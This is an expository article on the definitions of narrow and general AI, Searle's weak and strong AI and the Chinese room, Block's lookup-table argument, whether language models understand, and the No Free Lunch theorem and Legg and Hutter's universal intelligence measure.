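# Narrow and general artificial intelligence, weak and strong AI, and what counts as AGI

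## The terms and where they came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things people do by thinking, and the phrase also covers the machines themselves. They are often sorted by breadth. A narrow AI performs well on one task or a small family of tasks, and cannot take on others without being rebuilt or retrained. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do, or learn to do, about the range of tasks that people can. Definitions of AGI differ on how wide that range is, how well the system must perform, and what evidence would show that it qualifies. So two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree over whether it is AGI.

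Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard example of narrow AI. It could only play chess, and its engineers would have had to rebuild much of it to make it play checkers. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists it alongside AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than any human scientist. The nearest example of general AI is a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. People use the same model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to translate a contract, find a bug in a program and plan a holiday, without rebuilding it for each task. People disagree about whether that is general enough to count as AGI.

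A system's breadth is separate from how well it performs. As Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general. A spectacular result in a single field, even a hard one, is therefore weak evidence of generality.

The philosopher John Searle used "weak AI" and "strong AI" to name two views about computers rather than two kinds of computer, so his distinction is separate from the one between narrow and general AI. Weak AI is the view that computers are useful tools for studying or imitating minds. Strong AI, which Searle described in order to argue against it, is the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and understands. Deep Blue's designers, for example, could have held either view and built the same machine.

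### From a general aim to specialised systems

The people who named the field had general intelligence in mind. In August 1955, four researchers sought funding for ten men to meet for two months at Dartmouth College the following summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The researchers wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group might make a significant advance on one or more of these goals in a summer. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of existing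 computers.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) calls the name a marketing term from its first use, one that tied diverse problems together for a funder and distanced the group from Norbert Wiener's rival work on cybernetics. The problems were diverse, ranging from networks of artificial neurons to a theory of how hard a calculation is, but the proposers presented them as aspects of one problem, intelligence itself. In 1955, "artificial intelligence" already meant most of what people now mean by "artificial general intelligence".

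Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who both attended the Dartmouth workshop, used the word "general" in the name of the General Problem Solver, a program they wrote with Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s. The program compared descriptions of the present state and the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked up an operation that tends to reduce that kind of difference. If it could not yet apply the operation, it made removing the obstacle a subgoal and repeated the process. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent taking a child to nursery school. The parent needs to reduce the distance to the school and could do so by car, but the car will not start, so fixing the battery becomes the next goal.

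Although the procedure was general, the program as a whole was not, because for each new kind of problem a person had to write down the objects, the permitted operations and a table of which operations reduce which differences. Once somebody had done that for a set of logic exercises, or for a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, the program could search for a solution, but the person had already done much of the thinking. Many problems also don't come in that form. Someone deciding whether to trust a business partner, for example, has no list of permitted operations to search through.

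The field had divided over two definitions of AI. In 1968 Minsky defined it as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if humans did them. This defines AI by task, so if chess takes intelligence in a person, a program that plays chess is AI, however it works and whatever else it cannot do. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation*, points out two awkward consequences, that machines can do such tasks without having any intelligence and that once a machine does one, people stop regarding it as a problem for AI. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, contrasts Minsky's definition with a second one, under which AI is about getting machines to do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". The chess program Deep Blue meets Minsky's definition but falls far short of the second.

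The second definition is usually credited to John McCarthy, but Chollet makes clear that the wording is Hernández-Orallo's paraphrase. McCarthy's own one-line definition, from 2007, was "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", which doesn't mention novelty. He came closer in the draft of a 1971 lecture, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, where he granted that programs for chess or theorem-proving had been worthwhile but asked for attention to "a general artificial intelligence that can tackle any problem doable by a human". This is nearly the modern phrase, decades early, but it describes breadth and would allow any amount of preparation. Chollet reports that McCarthy thought better knowledge bases were the key to generality, which means giving the machine more knowledge beforehand. The paraphrase therefore probably overstates his emphasis on learning. Alan Turing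 is a better ancestor for that idea, since he suggested in 1950 that a machine might pick up skills much as a child does.

In people, skill at a particular task is nearly enough to show intelligence, which helps explain why anyone thought it would be enough in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some broader ability to learn it, and would presumably have learned other things with the same ability. Chollet argues that this inference fails for a machine whose programmers supplied the skill, because the intelligence it displays is largely theirs.

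Researchers had reasons besides a bad definition to turn to specialised systems. With narrow tasks, they could say exactly what they wanted and measure whether they had got it, which is Chollet's explanation for the success of these systems. A chess program wins or loses, and an image classifier labels a certain share of its pictures correctly, a figure that rival teams can try to beat. Nobody had a comparable score for general intelligence. The larger ambition had also acquired a bad reputation, partly through forecasts such as Simon's in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. McCarthy (1987), in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, returned to the subject of the old lecture and found the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser that by the 1990s anyone who even talked about building real thinking machines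 was considered "a nutcase".

### Who coined "AGI"

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as machines that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require a human mind. His examples include running a mine or a factory, flying an airplane and planning a battle. He did not require such systems to copy the brain or be conscious. He cared whether they could replace people, because people get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars, which had so far limited how fast a country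 could arm.

Gubrud thought that matching human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability, because a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence could still work without breaks, have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and be copied without twenty years of schooling. This first use of the term already links generality to superhuman performance, although Gubrud argues from one to the other and does not treat them as the same thing.

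The second coinage was independent of the first. Around 2002, Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond". Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because, as he later told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but nobody had a better idea. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

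The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel had in mind, and "narrow AI" for its opposite. Goertzel gives two reasons for not adopting "strong AI". Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of existing systems and a poor description of a chess program as strong as Deep Blue. Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" in Searle's sense. "General intelligence" had a useful link to the g factor in psychology, the statistical factor that accounts for the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. Goertzel wrote that every real system will be better at some problems than at others, so he did not use the new name to mean total generality. He thought some systems could still be more general than others, and he treats how general a system is as distinct from how intelligent it is.

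Gubrud used AGI to mean a kind of machine, defined by the jobs it could take over. Goertzel and his friends also used it as the name for a body of research. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) "christen" that research in *Artificial general intelligence*, the book that eventually resulted (Goertzel remembers the year as 2005). They write that it differs from other research in its explicit focus on engineering general intelligence in the short term. Goertzel has openly said that he also hoped to attract money and volunteers to his own projects, which puts the naming in the same tradition as the Dartmouth grant proposal, at least as Bender reads it.

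In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new term as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal after projects like Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that separated researchers doing meaningful work from those wasting their time on games. Both accounts can be true, and Bryson's fits Goertzel and Pennachin's own text, where they call the research they contrast with theirs "run-of-the-mill". Bryson adds that many of the supposedly narrow goals later helped to advance machine intelligence more broadly.

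### Two distinctions that popular usage merges

Both coinages left open whether such a system would have a mind. Gubrud said that his systems need not be conscious, and Goertzel avoided "strong AI" partly because Searle's sense of the term would have raised the question. Narrow and general describe what a system can do, while weak and strong, in Searle's sense, are positions on whether running the right program is enough for having a mind. A machine could conceivably do every job in the economy without being conscious, and someone who believed this of a machine could call it AGI and still reject strong AI. A machine might also conceivably have experiences but only a fairly small set of skills, as a honeybee does if it has experiences at all.

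The words make the distinctions easy to confuse. "Weak" sounds like "limited", and Kurzweil paired "strong" from one distinction with "narrow" from the other. Many writers now use "strong AI" as a synonym for AGI. People probably also confuse the distinctions because, until recently, every broadly competent being anyone had dealt with was also conscious, so there was no need to separate the two properties in ordinary talk. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean either superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the human level) or something else: "does it have a soul or is it conscious?"

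The claim that a system can do most human jobs is separate from the claim that it has an inner life, and evidence for or against one does not settle the other.

### What a claim of AGI has to fix

In September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. A claim like theirs is neither clearly true nor clearly false until someone specifies four things. The first is whether the claim is about having a mind or about performance. The second is scope, meaning the set of tasks over which the system is supposed to be general. The third is the standard of comparison, since "as good as a human" could mean a typical adult, a trained professional or the best person alive. The fourth is which tests or what record of use would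 show that the system meets that standard across that scope.

Gubrud's definition is fairly specific. The property it uses is performance, and its scope is industry and war, which is wide but leaves out raising a child. The standard is the human who would otherwise do the job, though Gubrud does not say how good that human must be. He also does not say what evidence would show that a system is "usable", which could mean one successful demonstration or ten years of service.

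Whether a real system counts as AGI can depend on any of these choices. A model that outperforms most office workers at computer work but cannot unload a dishwasher could plausibly be called AGI if the scope is computer work, but clearly not if the scope includes housework. OpenAI's charter sets the scope at "most economically valuable work", which includes a good deal of work done away from a desk. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a *Nature* commentary in which four researchers hold that today's systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". A critic can accept all their evidence and still reject those standards. The following sections discuss these choices in turn, beginning with minds and performance.

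## Whether the question is about minds or about performance

When people call a machine intelligent, they may be describing what it can do or saying that it has a mind. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, had no objection to weak AI, the view that the computer is useful in the study of the mind mainly as "a very powerful tool" for stating and testing hypotheses. He argued against strong AI, the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" that literally understands things, and that its program also explains how people understand things.

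Neither definition mentions how many things the computer can do, and Searle's example was a very narrow program. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written it to answer questions about short stories set in restaurants. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer that he did not, although the story doesn't state this. It used a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI claimed that the program understood the story.

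### The Chinese room

To test this claim, Searle imagined doing what the program does. In his thought experiment, he is alone in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles because he knows no Chinese. People outside pass in a second batch and then a third, along with rules in English for matching characters across batches by their shapes and for choosing which characters to pass back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the characters he passes back his answers.

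Suppose the rules are so good that Searle's answers in Chinese are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He still has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. If the people outside also pass in stories in English, he answers questions about those equally well, and he understands them. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell the two cases apart, so Searle concludes that giving the right answers is not the same as understanding. He also concludes that Schank's computer doesn't understand its stories, because in the Chinese case he has everything the computer has and still doesn't understand the story.

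Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion. In paraphrase, they are:

1. Computer programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to the symbols' shapes, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have content. A thought about last year's election is about that election.
3. Form is not sufficient for content. Someone can manipulate symbols correctly without knowing what they mean.
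4. Therefore, running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

Searle denied only that anything could think solely because it runs the right program, which is a narrower conclusion than people often suppose. He thought machines can think, because he regarded people as biological machines. He also thought something made of silicon might turn out to think, and called this an empirical question. Strong AI implies that any system running the right program must have a mind, even if it is built out of beer cans and windmills. One counterexample would refute this claim, but a particular computer might still have a mind for another reason, such as the physical properties of its parts.

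Searle's argument depends mostly on the premise that form is not sufficient for content. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but they object that he isn't entitled to this premise, because the researchers he was criticising were betting that the right manipulation of symbols would produce understanding, and the premise assumes that it would not. The Churchlands compare Searle to a sceptic in the 1860s who tests James Clerk Maxwell's suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves by moving a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light, and declares Maxwell refuted. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is too low to be visible by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, so the sceptic's failure to see light shows nothing about what light is.

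The comparison shows that being unable to imagine how symbols could produce understanding is weak evidence that they can't. But Searle has a better reason, which is that he is in the room himself and can report that he doesn't understand Chinese. His report settles the question only if he is the one who would have to understand Chinese.

### Four replies

According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese, including the rules, the stored characters and the scratch paper. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of this, do the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle adds that if taking in information and giving out the right results were enough for understanding, his stomach would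 understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that David Cole and Ned Block argue in response that memorising the rules would not turn Searle into the system, but would produce something more like two people in one head. Cole points out that if someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would express the memories and opinions of whatever character the program produces, not Searle's. So if anyone understands the questions, it is not Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese does not show that nobody does. The entry also reports that the physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a second understanding could accompany the man's work without affecting his own consciousness.

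The systems reply works as a defence. Searle infers that because the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in the room does, and that inference is invalid without a further premise. But the reply does not show that the system understands. Offering its fluent answers as proof assumes that such answers are enough to prove understanding, which Searle disputes.

Another suggestion is that the program needs a body. A computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs could learn what a hamburger is much as a child does, by seeing and handling one. Searle answers this robot reply by imagining himself inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese characters that reach him now come from the camera, and some that he passes out move the legs, but he doesn't know this. He has more symbols to handle and understands no more than before. He also notes that anyone who makes this reply concedes that thinking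 is more than manipulating symbols, because they have added a connection to the outside world.

Because of this concession, the robot reply cannot save strong AI as Searle defined it. It may still support the more interesting idea that a computer could understand partly because of how it is connected to the world. Many philosophers think mental states get their content this way. On this view, roughly, a system has the concept of a kiwi if one of its internal states is connected in the right way to the presence of kiwis. Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection, not that every kind would fail. That seems correct, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

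In the brain simulator reply, a program reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. If the machine doesn't understand the story, it is hard to see why she does. Searle thinks this is an odd reply from supporters of strong AI, who had claimed that one could understand the mind without studying the brain. He then replaces the computer with a vast arrangement of water pipes, one connection for each synapse, and a man who opens and closes valves according to a rule book. The system produces the right answers, but he thinks it would be absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. Just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anybody wet, he argues, a simulation of the brain copies the pattern of firing without the brain's power to cause mental states.

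Searle's position is weaker here than against the robot. He can no longer rely on his own ignorance of Chinese, because the man with the valves is a minor part of the machinery. His argument now depends on a feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. The rainstorm comparison also helps him less than it seems to, since an artificial heart copies what a heart does and really pumps blood. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes that a simulation really has a property when that property depends only on how a system's parts are organised. Wetness plainly depends on more than that, and the dispute is over whether understanding does too.

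The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn illustrated the difficulty by imagining that surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way. The patient would go on talking as before. On Searle's view, Pylyshyn wrote, the patient would at some point stop meaning anything by the words. Searle would need to explain when this happens and why nobody, perhaps including the patient, would notice.

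According to the other minds reply, people judge whether others understand Chinese by their behaviour, so a machine that behaves the same way should get the same verdict. Searle answers that the issue is what people attribute to each other when they say that someone understands, not how they know it. He argues that if symbol manipulation can produce the right outputs without understanding, then understanding must be something else. He agrees that it would be natural to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, but says that he would withdraw the attribution if he learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. When people attribute minds to dogs and apes, they can rely on the animals being made of similar stuff to themselves.

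Searle is right to separate what understanding is from the evidence for it, but his position leaves him with no way to detect understanding from behaviour, however much he observes. If visitors from another planet held long conversations with us, we would apparently have to examine their insides before deciding whether they meant anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related problem about evolution. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so it could not have favoured understanding if a creature without it could behave in all the same ways.

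Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument succeeds. Much of the disagreement is over functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of its causal role, not the material it is made of. The encyclopedia quotes Julian Baggini, who thinks many would say that functionalism never recovered from Searle's attack, and Daniel Dennett, who calls the argument "clearly a fallacious and misleading argument".

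### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against judging by behaviour alone in a different way, which doesn't require any view about whether programs in general can think. Block rejected the idea that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This is a refined version of the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. By "intelligence" Block meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever.

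Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. People could type only a finite number of different conversations in that time. Imagine that a large team of programmers writes down every one in which the second speaker's contributions are all sensible. They might decide to answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores the whole list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. Each time the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that matches every line so far and types its next line, until the hour is up.

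The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge asks, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but is copying each grandmaster's moves and playing them against the other.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, though the process need not resemble a human one. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked quite differently from ours. Block also holds that if a machine had general methods of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would belong to it rather than to its designers, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child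 rather than the parents. The lookup table is unintelligent because its processing is so simple, and it would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block uses an estimate that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and arbitrarily supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is 10<sup>15</sup> raised to the 100th power, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, which is far more than the number of particles in the universe.

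Block's main response is that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable case of sensible conversation without intelligence is enough to refute it. Similarly, a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive would be a bad one, even if nobody had a better one. He also suggests ways to shrink the machine, such as limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, and storing the shared beginnings of conversations only once. The programmers could also settle for doing as well as ordinary people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. He admits that such tricks only postpone the explosion in the number of conversations.

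Some AI researchers would rather change the definition of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the task of intelligence as averting this kind of explosion, so one could define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an explosive amount of search. Dennett told Block that he favoured a definition like this. Block replies that it concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. Another critic, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, tries to save the behavioural approach by arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. To answer Block this way, the critic has to find a flaw in the conversation that the programmers could not have anticipated and fixed.

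Block's argument refutes the definition, but it does much less to weaken behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Nobody can build the full table, so a real machine that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge chooses must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. That inference fails when the questions are few and the developers know them in advance. They could easily make a table of answers to a hundred exam questions, and a perfect score from a machine that used it would not be evidence of intelligence.

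Block and Searle are often cited together, but Searle thinks that no program is sufficient for a mind, while Block thinks that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. For Block, it matters how the causal relations among a system's states compare with those among ours. Someone can therefore accept Block's lookup table as a counterexample and still reject Searle's Chinese room argument.

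### Whether language models understand

Schank's group wrote their program's knowledge of restaurants by hand. A large language model acquires its knowledge from text, through adjustments to the connections in an artificial neural network, and it can write pages of text that its developers did not foresee. It also can't be Block's machine, because a model with a trillion adjustable numbers could hold only a minuscule fraction of 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations.

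These differences don't place language models beyond Searle's argument. In 1990 he considered neural networks, which were then small, and imagined a "Chinese gym" full of men who speak no Chinese and each do the work of one part of the network. He argued that one man with a rule book could carry out the same computation step by step, so doing the work in parallel could not add understanding. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* maintains that language models fatally undermine the Chinese room argument. Their fluency alone can't do that, because Searle assumed perfect fluency from the start. A better objection would have to come from what happens inside the models, or from an account of understanding that he did not consider.

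Many sceptics about language models use arguments similar to Searle's. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) recounts a thought experiment by Emily Bender, who compares a model to a person who knows no Thai and spends unlimited time in a locked library of Thai books. The person might learn which strings of letters tend to follow which, and might even give plausible responses, but would never learn what the words mean. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's version of the problem, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Words eventually have to connect to something outside language, such as things the learner can see or do.

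This objection is to learning from text alone, whereas Searle's is to computation of any kind. A camera might help the person in the library, but Searle thinks it would make no difference to the man in the room. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) develops the objection into what its author calls a semi-formal proof that language models cannot understand their own conversations. The argument assumes that models only read text in training, and that understanding language requires understanding the world first. Even if the proof is right about models trained only on text, it would need a further step to cover the many current models that also learn from images and from the results of their own actions.

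*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) defends the other side, at least against the more sweeping sceptics. It grants that there are good reasons to doubt whether the models' apparent understanding is genuine, but argues that many strong objections to describing AI in human terms depend on misconceptions about both human cognition and AI. It also argues that a simple objective can give rise to complicated intermediate ones, and cites experimental evidence that this happens in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For example, if a model is trained to predict the next word in text that contains thousands of worked sums, learning to add is a good way to predict what comes after the equals sign.

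The two sides often mean different things by "understand". *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) asks in what sense the models understand language, drawing on the philosophical literature on understanding. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer define understanding as causal knowledge about concepts, which are internal models of oneself and the outside world. On that definition, researchers can test for understanding by looking for such models inside a network and checking whether the network uses them. The evidence could show, for example, that a system understands arithmetic but has a poor grasp of how liquids behave. If understanding requires conscious experience, as Searle's later work suggests, nobody has a comparable test.

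The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, answered that it understood English words, and minutes later, when asked about Searle, that it did not truly understand meaning. Neither answer is good evidence of whether the model understands, because people have written both many times in the kind of text it learned from.

### How the two distinctions cross

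A system can be narrow or general, and it can have a mind or lack one, so there are four possible combinations. The examples in the table are conceivable cases, and some depend on disputed assumptions.

| | Without a mind | With a mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A pocket calculator | A robot that can only herd sheep but has a dog's consciousness, desires and beliefs |
| **General** | A computer that can do any job a person can, if Searle is right and nothing besides its program could give it a mind | A machine with the same range that also reproduces whatever in the brain causes thought |

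The computer in the bottom left would be AGI by any definition based on performance. Searle could agree that it ran a hospital well and still say that it understood nothing. The sheep-herding robot is the opposite case. Building one would be a momentous achievement and might raise moral questions about how to treat it, but the robot would not be AGI.

The Chinese room argument matters to disputes about AGI when someone's definition requires a mind. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean a machine that understands things as people do needs a reply to Searle as well as evidence that the machine gives excellent answers. The argument also matters to whether a successful program would explain human thought, and to whether people could have obligations to the machine, so far as that depends on its having experiences. If the argument is sound, it establishes only that running the program does not guarantee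 a mind.

Searle's Chinese room argument has no bearing on whether a machine can manage a mine, win a lawsuit or put accountants out of work. Searle supposes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so he gives no reason to expect a program to fail at anything. Some critics do expect a lack of understanding to cause mistakes, but that is a separate, testable prediction.

Block's lookup table is a bigger problem for a definition of AGI based only on performance. Block argues that programmers could in principle extend the table to cover everything a robot might see and do, and the robot would then behave like a person in every situation. Anyone who denies that this robot is generally intelligent needs a definition that also covers how a system produces its answers, for example by requiring it to handle tasks nobody prepared it for.

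## Which tasks "general" has to cover

A definition of AGI based on performance has to specify which tasks count. Deep Blue is general over chess because it can handle any chess position, but even the most versatile person isn't general over all tasks, since no one can multiply two ten-digit numbers at a glance. The tasks that count could be as broad as every possible task or as narrow as the work people do on a computer.

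### Every possible task

Under the broadest definition, a general system does well at any possible task. The No Free Lunch theorem, from work by David Wolpert and William Macready in the 1990s, rules this out if all possible tasks count equally.

To see why, suppose a forager has tried most of the kinds of mushroom in a wood and remembers which ones made her ill. Two kinds remain, and each is either edible or poisonous, so there are four possibilities. The table shows how many kinds she gets right with each of three guesses.

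| What the two kinds really are | Guess: both edible | Guess: both poisonous | Guess: first edible, second poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edible, edible | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Edible, poisonous | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Poisonous, edible | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Poisonous, poisonous | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

Her one remaining guess also averages one right, as does tossing a coin. However she reasons from the mushrooms she has tried, she must choose one of these guesses, and any guess about a single mushroom is correct in exactly two of the four cases. With 1,000 untried kinds, every method would average 500 right. A learner that beats chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others.

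Taking the average means treating all four possibilities as equally likely, whatever the forager has already learned, which assumes that experience is no guide to anything new. In a real wood, if ten red mushrooms with white spots have made her ill, she has a good reason to avoid the eleventh. A labelling of 1,000 mushrooms picked at random from all the possible ones would almost certainly look like a record of coin tosses, with no connection between a mushroom's appearance and its effects. Our world is different because it has physical laws, and similar things tend to behave in similar ways. Chollet also points out that the tasks that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all conceivable tasks.

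So the theorem shows that every learner needs some assumptions about which patterns are likely, but it leaves open whether one system could do well at everything that comes up in our world. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to argue that competence at every computable task is not a feasible goal. It also argues that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. That would follow if every task needed its own share, but someone who has learned to add does not have to learn each of the infinitely many sums separately. How many tasks a system can cover depends on how much they have in common.

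### Universal intelligence

If a uniform spread is the problem, one could keep every task but weight some more heavily. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) does this with a mathematical definition of intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Shane Legg had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" a few years earlier.

In their framework, an agent (a person, a program or anything else that acts) takes turns with an environment. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. Legg and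 Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test can take this form. They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

where:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including random ones, in which the total reward can never exceed 1. Each μ is one of these environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in the environment μ.
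- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for all the environments in E.

The term 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of an environment, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, though the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. 10 is the correct answer on an intelligence test, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that likewise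 rewards agents, on average, for choosing the simpler pattern.

Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one, and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have tended to bring rewards scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. This ranking seems right for a measure of breadth.

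To see how the weights work, suppose there are only two environments. The first has complexity 2, so its weight is 2<sup>−2</sup>, or 0.25. The second has complexity 5, so its weight is 2<sup>−5</sup>, or 0.03125. Agent A scores 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, while agent B scores 0.5 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

- A scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1 = 0.228.
- B scores 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 0.9 = 0.153.

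A is ahead, even though B has the higher plain average (0.7 against 0.5). If the complexities are swapped, the first environment has complexity 5 and the second has complexity 2.

- A scores 0.03125 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.053.
- B scores 0.03125 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.241.

B is now more than four times as intelligent as A, although both agents behave exactly as before.

Such a swap is possible because the length of a program depends on the computer it is written for. On a machine with a built-in instruction for the rules of chess, a program that describes chess could be a few bits long, while on most other machines it would be far longer. One can run any program on another machine by putting a fixed translator in front of it, so changing the machine can add no more to an environment's complexity than the length of the translator. But translators can be much longer than three bits, and a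 three-bit change in complexity is enough to multiply or divide an environment's weight by eight. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents ranks higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machines were simple.

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. Their example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. They imagine an environment that gives no reward for ever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward for ever otherwise. On a different reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0, and any agent that opens differently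 scores close to 1. They use a similar environment, which punishes every departure from a given way of behaving, to show that an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

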